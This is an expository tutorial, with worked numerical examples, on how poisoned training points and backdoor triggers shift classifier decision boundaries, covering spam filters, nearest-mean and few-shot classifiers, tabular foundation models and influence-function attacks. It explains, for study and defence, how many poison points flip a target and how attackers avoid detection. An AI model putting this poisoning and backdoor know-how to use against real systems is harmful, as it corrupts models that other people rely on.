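# How poisoned training points move a classifier's decision boundary in feature space

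## Feature space, decision boundaries and ways to tamper with training data

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training examples to change the behaviour of the model that learns from them. The models here are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, or cat, dog or truck for a photograph. A training procedure uses labelled examples to fit the rule that separates the classes, so anyone who controls some of those examples has some control over the rule. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe how outsiders can get that control. They can leave corrupted data on the web for a harvesting program to collect, or send it to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot.

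A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class, and training determines where the boundaries between them lie. Poisoned training examples shift those boundaries.

### Feature vectors, scores and distances

A classifier works on numbers, so each input first becomes a feature vector, the list of numbers that represents it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), a public collection of 4,601 emails, describes each email by 57 numbers. Forty-eight of them give the percentage of the email's words that match a particular word, such as "remove" or "order". Six do the same for particular characters, and three measure runs of consecutive capital letters. The legitimate emails came from the donors' own work and personal correspondence, and one donor was George Forman, so the word "george" is a sign of legitimate mail in this data. For images, the pixel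 intensities can be used directly as features. Johnson (2019), in lecture slides on linear classifiers, treats a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three intensities per pixel, as an array of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

Each feature vector is a point in feature space, which has one dimension per feature. Two emails with identical counts map to the same point even if their wording is very different, so no classifier that works on these features can tell them apart.

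A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, called the bias:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The sign of the score determines the class. Suppose a toy spam filter has two features, the percentage of words that are "remove" (x₁) and the percentage that are "george" (x₂), with w = (3, −4) and b = −1. A 100-word email that contains "remove" three times and "george" once has the feature vector (3, 1). Its score is 9 − 4 − 1 = 4, which is positive, so the filter classifies it as spam.

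The decision boundary is the set of points with score zero, here the line 3x₁ − 4x₂ = 1. With 57 features it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line in more dimensions. The vector w stands at right angles to it. *Linear Models for Classification*, a chapter of Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, uses that fact to turn a score into a distance. Start from the point x⊥ on the boundary nearest to x and walk a distance r along the direction of w, so that x = x⊥ + r·w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Take the product of both sides with w and add b. The term for x⊥ vanishes, because its score is zero, and what remains is the signed distance:

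r = (w·x + b)/‖w‖

In the toy filter, ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the email at (3, 1) is in the spam region, 4/5 = 0.8 from the boundary. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number scales every score but doesn't change any distance.

Changing b slides the boundary parallel to its old position. If b drops from −1 to −6, every score falls by 5 and every signed distance by 5/5 = 1. The email at (3, 1), which was 0.8 from the line on the spam side, ends up 0.2 from it on the legitimate side.

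Changing the direction of w turns the boundary. Suppose b stays at −1 and w becomes (1.4, −4.8), which has the same length but points about 21 degrees away from the old direction. The email at (3, 1) now scores −1.6 and lies 0.32 on the legitimate side. An email at (1, 0), with one "remove" per hundred words and no "george", remains spam, and its distance from the boundary drops only from 0.4 to 0.08. Sliding the boundary changes all distances by the same amount, whereas the effect of a turn depends on where a point lies. This difference matters to an attacker who wants one particular email misclassified without anyone noticing other changes.

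With more than two classes, each class i has its own weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The boundary between classes i and j is (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0. This has the same form as the two-class boundary, so the same geometry holds for each pair.

### Training as loss minimisation

Training chooses w and b. Write the label of a training point as y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail, and write s for its score. The product ys is then positive when the classification is right, and it grows as the point moves deeper into the correct region. A loss ℓ turns ys into a penalty, and training looks for the w and b that make the total penalty over all n training points as small as possible:

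minimise ℓ(y₁s₁) + ℓ(y₂s₂) + … + ℓ(yₙsₙ), where sᵢ = w·xᵢ + b

The obvious penalty is one for an error and nothing otherwise. But this function is not differentiable, as *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) notes, and most training algorithms follow gradients. Practitioners substitute one of these:

squared loss: (1 − ys)²

logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−ys))

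hinge loss: max(0, 1 − ys)

Some texts write the squared loss as (y − s)², which is equivalent when y is ±1. *Supervised Classification* (2017) connects each loss to a linear classifier. The squared loss gives the least-squares classifier, the logistic loss gives logistic regression, and the hinge loss is the basis of the support vector machine, whose boundary depends on only a few of the training points. The values below use natural logarithms and show how the three losses differ.

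| ys | Position of the point | Squared | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | wrong side | 9 | 2.13 | 3 |
| 0 | on the boundary | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | right side | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | far on the right side | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the last row, the squared loss is 4 for a point far on its correct side, the same as for a point on the wrong side with ys = −1. Bishop's chapter illustrates the consequence by adding a group of points to a two-class data set, far from the boundary and correctly classified from the start. The least-squares boundary shifts markedly to a worse position, but the logistic regression boundary does not. So a poison point can do damage even if its label is correct, at least under some losses.

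### Curved boundaries and kernels

Many classes cannot be separated by a straight line. To handle this, a feature map φ replaces the input x with a new list of numbers φ(x), and a linear classifier then computes the score w·φ(x) + b. *CS229 Lecture Notes* (Ng and Ma, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example, in which a cubic function of x is a linear function of the features 1, x, x² and x³.

In two dimensions, suppose that one class lies inside a circle of radius 2 around the origin and the other outside it. Use the map

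φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²)

and set w = (1, 0, 1) and b = −4. The score is x₁² + x₂² − 4. In input space the boundary is the circle; in the space of the three new features it is a flat plane. The point (1, 1) scores −2 and falls inside, and the point (2, 1) scores 1 and falls outside. Distances do not carry over from one space to the other. The point (2, 1) lies about 0.24 from the circle but 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 from the plane.

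A kernel is a function that computes the inner product of two mapped points directly from the original points, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). For this map the kernel is (x·x′)², and Davenport and Romberg (2017) derive φ by expanding the square. For the points (1, 1) and (2, 1), the plain inner product is 3 and its square is 9. Mapping the points first and then taking their inner product also gives 1·4 + √2·2√2 + 1·1 = 9. For an image of 3,072 numbers, the corresponding map has about 4.7 million features, and the kernel avoids computing any of them. This is useful because a support vector machine can be trained using only inner products between data points (Davenport and Romberg, 2017).

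Deep networks also learn their feature extractor φ from the training data, so poisoning can move the points in feature space as well as the decision boundary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) splits a model into φ and a classifier f on top of it. In the fine-tuning it covers, a user adapts a downloaded model to new data, and only f changes.

### Moving the boundary or moving the input

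*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) surveys attacks on classifiers, mainly deep networks, and defences against them. It covers poisoning, backdoors, evasion at test time and the reverse engineering of a classifier through queries. The journal version appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in March 2020 as *Adversarial Learning Targeting Deep Neural Network Classification*, and its abstract describes the same scope.

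Evasion and poisoning can produce the same mistake. In evasion, the attacker moves the input across a fixed boundary. A spammer facing the toy filter could replace two neutral words in the email at (3, 1) with "george", which moves it to (3, 3) and gives it a score of −4. The filter treats all other mail as before. In poisoning, the email stays at (3, 1) and the attacker tampers with the training data until w and b have changed enough to put the email on the other side of the boundary. Any other email that the boundary passes over also changes class.

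Evasion and poisoning both appeared early in attacks on naive Bayes spam filters, which combine the evidence of individual words. Miller and colleagues describe work in which spammers could evade a filter by padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail, or poison it by sending legitimate-looking messages from a blacklisted address. The filter treated these messages as new examples of spam and updated on them. Goldblum and colleagues report a similar attack on the filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker plants words from ordinary correspondence in messages that are labelled as spam, raising the spam score of the victim's real mail. The attacker can take these words from samples of the victim's mail or, without samples, from a dictionary of likely words.

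### What an attacker changes, wants and knows

An attacker can change the sum that training minimises in three ways. First, adding a poison point with features x′ and label y′ adds the term ℓ(y′(w·x′ + b)). Second, flipping a label leaves the point where it is but reverses the sign of y, so ℓ(ys) becomes ℓ(−ys). For a point with ys = 3, this raises the hinge loss from 0 to 4 and the squared loss from 4 to 16 before training adjusts w and b. Third, the attacker can change an existing point's features from x to x + δ and keep its label. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a linear support vector machine whose boundary moves considerably when a single training point is altered in this way.

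Which of these options an attacker uses often depends on whether they have access to the labels. If experts check every label, flipping labels won't work, and Cinà and colleagues describe the clean-label attack as the way around this. The attacker changes the features too slightly for a person to notice, so the label still looks right.

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the overall error rate, so it pushes the boundary into regions where many clean inputs lie. A targeted attack needs to move the boundary past one target point or a small set of them, and the attacker usually prefers the rest of the boundary to stay where it is.

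In a backdoor attack, the poison points carry a pattern, called the trigger, together with the class label that the attacker wants, and the model learns to associate the two. The attacker then adds the trigger to an input at test time, so a backdoor involves tampering at both stages. We can show the effect by adding a third feature to the toy filter, with x₃ = 1 when an email contains some odd string of characters and x₃ = 0 otherwise. Suppose poisoned training gives this feature the weight −10 and leaves w₁, w₂ and b unchanged. Ordinary mail has x₃ = 0, so its scores do not change, and measuring the filter's accuracy on clean mail would not reveal the backdoor. The spam email at (3, 1), with the string added, scores 4 − 10 = −6 and gets through. In three dimensions the boundary has tilted steeply, but only in the x₃ direction, along which clean data never varies.

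The surveys categorize attacks differently. Miller and colleagues count backdoors as targeted attacks because the attacker picks the class that triggered inputs should receive. Cinà and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate category, and they distinguish the choice of victims from the choice of the wrong class.

How well an attacker can plan depends on how much they know about the classifier and its training. Miller and colleagues list five things an attacker might know: the feature space, the type of classifier, its learning algorithm, the algorithm's hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers in a network) and the training set. Someone who knows all five can compute the effect of a poison point before using it, and can search for a small set of points that does the most harm. This white-box case is often unrealistic, but Cinà and colleagues defend it as a worst-case test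 for defences. An attacker who knows less can train a substitute model on similar data and design poison against it, hoping that the poison also works on the real classifier. The early attacks on spam filters relied only on some idea of which words look legitimate or spammy. According to Miller and colleagues, a backdoor may require no knowledge of the classifier, and an attacker may need only some legitimate examples, a way to insert labelled points and perhaps a rough idea of the training set's size.

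To compare attacks, the same survey measures poisoning strength by the size of the change to each poisoned point and the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. For a backdoor with a faint, watermark-like pattern, the signal-to-noise ratio can be used instead of the size of the change. The fraction's denominator includes the poisoned points, so ten points added to 100 clean ones make up 9.1% of the training set, although they equal 10% of the clean data. Anyone comparing poisoning rates therefore has to check which denominator was used.

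Miller and colleagues warn that a stronger attack in this sense may also be easier to detect. The measure also doesn't account for where the poison points lie. If an added point already has ys ≥ 1 under the current boundary, its hinge loss is zero, and the w and b that minimised the old sum also minimise the new one, so an attacker could add a thousand such points without moving the boundary.

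## A nearest-mean classifier, moved one point at a time

A nearest-mean classifier averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearer. Every added point therefore moves the boundary unless it lies exactly at the mean of its class. Even points deep in their own class's region move it, unlike in a classifier trained with the hinge loss. Because the boundary depends only on the two means, the effect of a poison point is easy to calculate by hand.

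### Where the boundary lies

Let m₊ be the mean of the positive class and m₋ the mean of the negative class. An input x goes to the positive class when its squared distance to m₋ exceeds its squared distance to m₊. If we expand both squares, the term ‖x‖² cancels, and half the difference is

score = (m₊ − m₋)·x + (‖m₋‖² − ‖m₊‖²)/2

This is a linear classifier with w = m₊ − m₋ and the second term as b. The score is zero at the midpoint c = (m₊ + m₋)/2, so it equals w·(x − c). The boundary is the line through c perpendicular to the segment joining the two means.

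Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) use this classifier as their introductory example in *Kernel methods in machine learning*. They average the mapped points φ(x) instead of the inputs, so the same geometry holds in the kernel's feature space, and the boundary there is again flat. They call the method closely related to the support vector machine, although the two usually produce rather different vectors w.

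In text classification, this rule is called Rocchio classification. According to the Stanford NLP textbook, it ignores how widely a class is scattered. A document just on the Kenya side of the boundary between the classes "UK" and "Kenya" may fit the more scattered UK class better, but the rule still assigns it to Kenya. The rule also handles a class with two separate clusters badly, because the mean can fall in the gap between them. The textbook's example is a country that changed its name, with one cluster of documents about Burma from before 1989 and another about Myanmar from afterwards. A poisoner causes this second problem deliberately by adding a cluster to one class.

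### How far a mean moves

Suppose the negative class has n clean points, whose sum is n·m₋. An attacker adds k points at position p, all with the negative label. The new mean is (n·m₋ + k·p)/(n + k), and subtracting the old mean gives the shift:

shift of m₋ = k(p − m₋)/(n + k)

The mean moves in a straight line towards p, covering k/(n + k) of the distance. The same averaging moves the centre of an anomaly detector that keeps learning, as Kloft and Laskov (2010) show in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*.

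The positive mean stays where it is, so the midpoint moves half as far as the negative mean. If p lies on the line through both means, w keeps its direction and the boundary moves as far as the midpoint does.

Only the average of the poison points enters the new mean, so points at (4, 0), (8, 0), (6, 3) and (6, −3) have the same effect as four points at (6, 0). An attacker can therefore scatter the poison without weakening the attack.

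Moving one of a class's n existing points by δ also moves the class mean, by δ/n. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) shows that, for linear classifiers in a one-dimensional, two-class problem, moving a fraction α of a class's points by a distance ε has the same effect as moving all of them by αε. For class means, this follows because αn points each contribute ε/n, which adds up to αε.

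### Four points flip the target

In this example, each class has ten training points, the class means are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and every clean point lies within 0.8 of its class mean. The boundary is the vertical axis, x₁ = 0. The target point, (1, 0), belongs to the positive class and lies on the correct side of the boundary, 1 unit away.

The attacker adds poison points at (6, 0) with the negative label. Each is four units beyond the positive mean and eight units from the original negative mean, so k of them move the negative mean by 8k/(10 + k).

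A drawing of this has a horizontal axis from −3 to 7, with ten small circles around −2 for the negative class, ten crosses around 2 for the positive class and a tick at 1 for the target. The poison points then appear one at a time as circles at 6. After each one, a mark shows the new negative mean, and a vertical line halfway between that mean and 2 shows the new boundary.

| Poison points at (6, 0) | Negative mean, x₁ | Boundary, x₁ | Signed distance of the target | Class of the target |
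|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.000 | 0 | 1.000 | positive |
| 1 | −1.273 | 0.364 | 0.636 | positive |
| 2 | −0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | positive |
| 3 | −0.154 | 0.923 | 0.077 | positive |
| 4 | 0.286 | 1.143 | −0.143 | negative |
| 9 | 1.789 | 1.895 | −0.895 | negative |
| 10 | 2.000 | none | none | tie |
| 11 | 2.190 | 2.095 | 1.095 | positive |

The fourth poison point moves the boundary past the target. The classifier still gets all 20 clean training points right, because the clean positives all have x₁ of at least 1.2. It misclassifies only the four poison points, which are labeled negative but lie on the positive side. The negative mean is now at (0.286, 0), between the clean negatives and the poison, where there are no negative points.

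With ten poison points the two means coincide, so w and b are both zero, every input scores zero and there is no boundary. With eleven, the negative mean lies to the right of the positive mean, and the classifier labels everything to the left of 2.095 positive and everything to the right of it negative. It misclassifies all ten clean negatives, along with any clean positives to the right of 2.095. This achieves the goal of an attacker who wants to ruin the classifier, but an attacker who only wanted the target at (1, 0) misclassified has added too many points, because the target is back in the positive class.

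If the attacker continues, the negative mean approaches 6, the boundary approaches 4, and the classifier eventually labels every clean point positive.

Poison points with correct labels can also move this boundary. Four negative-labelled points at (−10, 0), far inside the negative region, move the negative mean to −4.286 and the boundary to −1.143. The classifier then labels an input at (−1, 0) as positive, even though it belongs to the negative class.

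Flipping a label can move both means, since one class gains a point and the other loses it. Relabelling a positive point at (2, 0), exactly on its class mean, leaves the positive mean unchanged but moves the negative mean to −1.636. The boundary moves to 0.182, half as far as one added poison point at (6, 0) would move it. Relabelling a positive point at (2.8, 0) pulls the negative mean further, to −1.564, but also lowers the positive mean to 1.911, which puts the boundary at 0.174. Distance matters a great deal for added points, but in this example it hardly matters which point along the line the attacker relabels.

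### How many points the attacker needs

The table covers one position of the poison. We can derive a general formula by drawing a circle centered on the target t that passes through the positive mean. The classifier assigns the target to the negative class exactly when the negative mean lies inside this circle, because the negative mean is then closer to t than the positive mean is.

For the target at (1, 0), the circle has radius 1 and cuts the horizontal axis at 0 and at 2. The right-hand crossing is the positive mean itself. The left-hand one is its mirror image on the other side of the target,

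m* = 2t − m₊

where all symbols now stand for positions along the line joining the means. To flip the target, the attacker has to move the negative mean past m*:

m₋ + k(p − m₋)/(n + k) > m*

Multiply by n + k and collect the terms in k. If p lies beyond m*, the result is

k > n(m* − m₋)/(p − m*)

With poison at (6, 0), the right-hand side is 10 × 2/6 ≈ 3.33, so the attacker needs at least four points, as in the table. The negative mean must also stay short of the positive mean, or the sides swap and the classifier puts the target back in its own class. The attack therefore works with four to nine points at this position.

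The position of the poison makes a large difference to the number:

| Position of the poison | Points needed to flip (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| (22, 0) | 1 |
| (6, 0) | 4 |
| (2, 0), on the positive mean | 11 |
| (1, 0), on the target | 21 |
| (0, 0) or further left | no number is enough |

The last row holds because a mean can approach p but never pass it. If p is at m* or short of it, no number of poison points can move the negative mean inside the circle. A single point is enough if it lies far enough away, since the shift formula doesn't limit p. But a point at (42, 0) or beyond is too far away, because it moves the negative mean up to or past the positive mean, and the attack on the target fails.

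The number of poison points needed also grows in proportion to n. With 1,000 clean points per class, the attacker needs 334 poison points at (6, 0), a poisoning rate of 16.7%. The small example's rate is a little higher, at 4/20 = 20%, only because the attacker has to add a whole number of points.

### Turning the boundary

So far the poison has been on the line through the two means. Now start again from the clean data and add five negative-labelled points at (−2, 6), straight above the negative mean. The shift is 5 × (0, 6)/15 = (0, 2), which puts the negative mean at (−2, 2). Then w = (2, 0) − (−2, 2) = (4, −2), the midpoint is (0, 1), and the boundary is

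4x₁ − 2(x₂ − 1) = 0, or x₂ = 2x₁ + 1

This line crosses the old vertical boundary at (0, 1) and leans to the right above that point. It has turned by about 27 degrees, since the tangent of the angle is the shift divided by the old distance between the means, or 2/4. Inputs in the upper wedge between the two lines change from positive to negative, and inputs in the lower wedge change from negative to positive.

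The point (0.5, 3), in the upper wedge, was 0.5 from the boundary on the positive side. It now scores −2 and lies 0.45 from the boundary on the negative side. Two poison points would have been enough to flip its classification. In the lower wedge, an input at (−0.3, 0) goes from negative to positive. The old target at (1, 0) is now further inside the positive region, 1.34 from the boundary instead of 1. All 20 clean training points are still classified correctly.

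The poison points at (−2, 6) also look correctly labelled, because they are on the negative side of both the old and new boundaries. A check for training points whose labels differ from the classifier's predictions would therefore miss them, though it would catch all four points at (6, 0). The points at (−2, 6) are still unusual, six units from the centre of a cluster whose clean members all lie within 0.8 units of it.

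A poison point that is neither on the line through the means nor directly above or below the negative mean both slides and turns the boundary. The part of the mean's shift along the line slides the boundary, and the part at right angles to the line turns it.

### Class means computed by large models

This classifier is also used in practice. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) studies classifiers built for a new task from a handful of labelled examples, with a large pretrained model as the feature extractor. One standard method, ProtoNet, averages the feature vectors of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. The paper's experiments use five images per class by default.

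With so few points, each one strongly affects the mean. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can replace images but not add them, so the class size is fixed. Replacing one of five points then moves the mean by a fifth of the distance between the old feature vector and the new one. In the worked example, if the negative class has five points at (−2, 0), replacing one with a point at (6, 0) moves the boundary to 0.8, and replacing two moves it to 1.6, past the target. To limit this effect, Wang and colleagues discard the largest and smallest distances before averaging. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea.

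A nearest-mean rule can also approximate some models that don't explicitly compute class means. Tabular foundation models are networks that take a table of labelled rows and an unlabelled row, and predict the missing label without training on that table. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took internal representations from the last layers of one such model, TabICLv2, averaged them by class and assigned each new row to the nearest average. Over 49 data sets, this rule reached an accuracy of 0.854, against 0.864 for the model itself. On a competing model, TabPFNv2, the rule reached only 0.523, against the model's 0.854, so it doesn't approximate all tabular foundation models well.

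TabICLv2 is easier to poison with a single row than a nearest-mean classifier with fixed features would be. In the worked example, an attacker who uses copies of the target needs 21 of them against a class of ten. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested TabICLv2 on 30 data sets with up to 2,400 labelled rows each, replacing one labelled row with an exact copy of the target row that carried the wrong label. One copy flipped an average of 53% of the predictions that had been correct, and three copies flipped almost all.

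The class means hardly moved in these attacks. Alparslan found that the cosine between each mean before and after poisoning stayed at 0.998 or above on average, as expected from the shift formula for one row among many. The target row's representation moved instead. For target rows that flipped, the cosine between the old and new representations fell to 0.78 with one poison row and to 0.51 with five. The network computes each row's representation from the whole table, so a change elsewhere in the table can move the target into the other class. Geometrically, this looks more like evasion than poisoning, since the input crosses a boundary that has barely moved, although the attacker changed only the labelled data.

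The nearest-mean rule is only an approximation here. With one poison row, about a quarter of the flipped targets were still nearer to the mean of their true class. In the same experiment, Alparslan also trained a logistic regression, which uses fixed features, on the poisoned tables, and one poison row flipped only 1.8% of its correct predictions. The shift formula is reliable as long as the poison doesn't change the feature vectors of other inputs.

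### Gradual movement, abrupt misclassification

In the worked example, the four poison points move the boundary by 0.364, 0.303, 0.256 and 0.220, each less than the one before. The target's predicted class changes only after the fourth point. Someone who monitored only that prediction would conclude after three points that the classifier had withstood the attack, although the target's distance from the boundary had fallen from 1 to 0.077. An attacker with this single target therefore needs all four points, while an indiscriminate attacker benefits from the first, after which the classifier mislabels any positive input between 0 and 0.364.

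An attacker needs the fewest poison points when those points stand out most. Miller and colleagues distinguish poison that is typical of the domain but mislabelled from poison that is atypical of it, such as a picture of a bird among pictures of vehicles. The points at (6, 0) are atypical, and an outlier filter would probably catch them. To avoid this, an attacker can move the poison to (2, 0), in the middle of the positive data, but then needs eleven points instead of four.

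Even those eleven are poorly hidden, since they outnumber the ten genuine positives around them. A published attack called Beta Poisoning has a similar weakness. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the attack's poison points lie close to the mean of the opposing class and very close to one another, and it proposes defences that look for these tight clusters. Scattering the points around (2, 0) would break up the cluster and leave the boundary the same, but someone could still notice the eleven wrong labels.

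How many extra points the attacker needs to stay inconspicuous depends on the clean data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, prove for Gaussian data that linear classifiers can resist indiscriminate poisoning when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker has to choose poison points from a small set. Their result concerns the overall error rate, not a single target, but by the count formula the attacker also needs more points when the classes are farther apart. If the class means move out to (−4, 0) and (4, 0), with the target still one unit short of the positive mean and the poison four units beyond it, the attacker needs 11 points instead of 4. If the poison has to stay on the positive mean, the same move raises the number from 11 to 31.

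## How one training point pulls a classifier fitted by minimising a loss

Unlike a nearest-mean classifier, logistic regression and support vector machines have no simple formula for their boundary. Training can instead start from any w and b and change them in small steps that lower the total loss. Each step goes against the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to w and b. The total gradient is a sum with one term per training point, so a single poison point's contribution is easy to isolate.

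### Two steps on the hinge loss

A training point with ys above 1 has zero hinge loss and therefore zero gradient. A point with ys below 1 violates the margin. Its loss is 1 − y(w·x + b), with slope −yx in w and −y in b. A step of size η on a poison point (x_p, y_p) that violates the margin therefore adds η·y_p·x_p to w and η·y_p to b. The score of a target x_t changes by

η·y_p·(x_p·x_t + 1)

The 1 comes from the bias and is the same for every input.

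Take w = (1, 0), b = 0 and η = 0.1, with a poison point at (2, 1) labelled −1 and a target at (0.5, 1). The dot product x_p·x_t is 2 and the bias update adds 1, so each step lowers the target's score by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

| Steps | w | b | Score of the poison point | Score of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.1) | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.2) | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

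The target changes class at the second step, while the poison point is still misclassified as positive. With no other data, the poison point would keep moving the boundary until its score reached −1, after five steps.

The scores of other inputs change by different amounts. The score of an input at (0.5, −2) stays the same, because its dot product with the poison point is −1, which cancels the bias term. The score of an input at (0.5, −3) rises by 0.1 per step, although the poison point has a negative label.

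### Similarity in feature space

The target's position enters the formula only through the dot product x_p·x_t, so a poison point changes the target's score to the extent that the two are similar in feature space, as measured by that product. The dot product also grows with the length of the vectors. A poison point at (6, 3), in the same direction as (2, 1) but three times as far from the origin, lowers the target's score by 0.7 and flips its predicted class in one step.

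If the classifier uses a kernel, k(x_p, x_t) replaces the dot product. The Gaussian or RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²) in its simplest form, falls off with distance. It is 0.78 for two points half a unit apart, 0.11 for the poison point and target above, and about 0.0001 for two points three units apart. The poison therefore affects only nearby points, apart from the uniform shift in the bias. The kernel never exceeds 1, so the attacker gains nothing by moving the poison further out.

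Which training points count as similar depends on the features. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed this with two classifiers for photographs of dogs and fish. The first was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel on the pixels. For a test photograph of a fish, training images far away in pixel space had almost no effect, nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt. The second was Inception, a deep image network, with only its last layer retrained. Pixel distance mattered much less for this classifier, and some of the most helpful training images for the fish were dogs that looked nothing like it.

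### Clean points pull back

Adding a clean positive point at (1, 1) to the worked example keeps the target positive after the second step. The clean point starts with ys = 1, so it contributes nothing to the first step. That step lowers its score to 0.6, so in the second step it violates the margin and raises the target's score by 0.1 × (1.5 + 1) = 0.25. The target's score therefore falls by only 0.05 in the second step, instead of 0.3, and ends at 0.15.

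Training ends where all the pulls add up to zero. This balance is easiest to calculate when n clean positive points and k negative-labelled poison points lie at the same position in feature space, and the classifier can give that position any score s. The squared loss then settles at s = (n − k)/(n + k), the logistic loss at s = ln(n/k), and the hinge loss at s = 1 for any k below n. With ten clean points and four poison points, the scores are 0.43, 0.92 and 1. Under all three losses, the classification stays positive as long as the clean points outnumber the poison, but the hinge score also stays at 1, so it doesn't reveal the attack. An attacker therefore does better by placing poison where few clean points pull against it.

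### The influence formula

Statisticians worked out in the 1970s how a fitted model responds when one data point gains a little weight, and Koh and Liang's paper brought the method into wide use in machine learning. Write θ for all the parameters together, here w and b, and R(θ) for the average loss over n training points. Training has found the minimum θ̂, where the gradient of R is zero. Now add a point z with a small weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ). At the new minimum, θ̂ + Δ, the gradient must again be zero:

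∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small Δ, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. But ∇R(θ̂) is zero. In the second term, the effect of Δ is a product of two small quantities, so it can be dropped. What remains is HΔ + ε·∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0. Adding one full training point to n others corresponds to ε = 1/n, which gives

Δ ≈ −(1/n)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

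Removing a point reverses the sign. The matrix H⁻¹/n replaces the step size η from the gradient step. The target's score changes in proportion to x_p·H⁻¹x_t, where each x now has an extra 1 at the end for the bias. This is again a similarity between poison and target, but it now also depends on the clean data.

### Directions in which clean data vary little

H measures how steeply the loss on the existing data rises when the parameters move. Suppose a classifier uses the squared loss and two uncorrelated features with mean zero, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 0.04. The entries of H for w₁ and w₂ are twice the variances, 8 and 0.08, so the corresponding entries of H⁻¹ are 0.125 and 12.5. A gradient of the same size therefore moves w₂ a hundred times as far as w₁. The second feature of clean points is close to zero, so changing w₂ hardly alters their scores or raises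 their losses. A poison point at (0, 1), which moves w₂, lies five standard deviations from the centre, whereas a point at (1, 0), which moves w₁, is only half a standard deviation away.

The trigger feature of a backdoor is the extreme case. If that feature is zero in all clean mail, H is zero in that direction and so has no inverse. The only resistance to the poisoned point's pull then comes from regularisation, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures add to the loss.

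A medical example from Koh and Liang shows how few points can control such a direction. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing all but four of the 24 children from the data. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The feature marking a patient as a child is zero for nearly everyone else, so hardly any other data affected its weight.

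H⁻¹ can also change the sign of an effect. Pixel intensities are never negative, so if only the dot product between images mattered, every training image of a 7 would make the classifier more inclined to label a test image a 7. In a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found many training 7s that had the opposite effect.

They also used influence to attack the dog-and-fish network, which classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they searched for a change to one of the 1,800 training images that would flip the prediction after retraining. The change had to be too small to show up in the training image's 8-bit version. They succeeded for 335 test images (57%). Altering two training images raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one of the predictions. In pixel space, the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between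 an image and its class mean, but in the network's feature space they moved by about the average distance, mostly in a direction of low variance. The procedure is mathematically equivalent to an earlier gradient attack on support vector machines.

### The pull of a distant point

The gradient of a linear classifier's loss is the product of the feature vector (with its extra 1), the label and a factor that depends on ys. Apart from a minus sign, this factor is 2(1 − ys) for the squared loss, 1/(1 + exp(ys)) for the logistic loss, and 1 or 0 for the hinge loss.

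| ys | Squared | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 22 | 1.00 | 1 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.05 | 0 |

The negative entry means that a squared-loss classifier lowers the score of a point that is already far on its correct side. For a point on the wrong side, the logistic and hinge factors never exceed 1, but they multiply x_p, whose length has no limit. Moving a mislabelled point ten times as far out makes its hinge gradient about ten times as large and its squared-loss gradient about a hundred times as large.

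How much of this survives full training depends on the clean data. Put five positive points at 1 and five negative points at −1 on a line, fix b at zero, and add one negative-labelled poison point at position p. Training then settles on these values of w:

| Poison point | Squared | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | grows without limit | 1 or more |
| p = 2 | 0.571 | 1.45 | 1 |
| p = 5 | 0.143 | 0.33 | 1 |
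| p = 11 | −0.008 | −0.015 | −0.091 |

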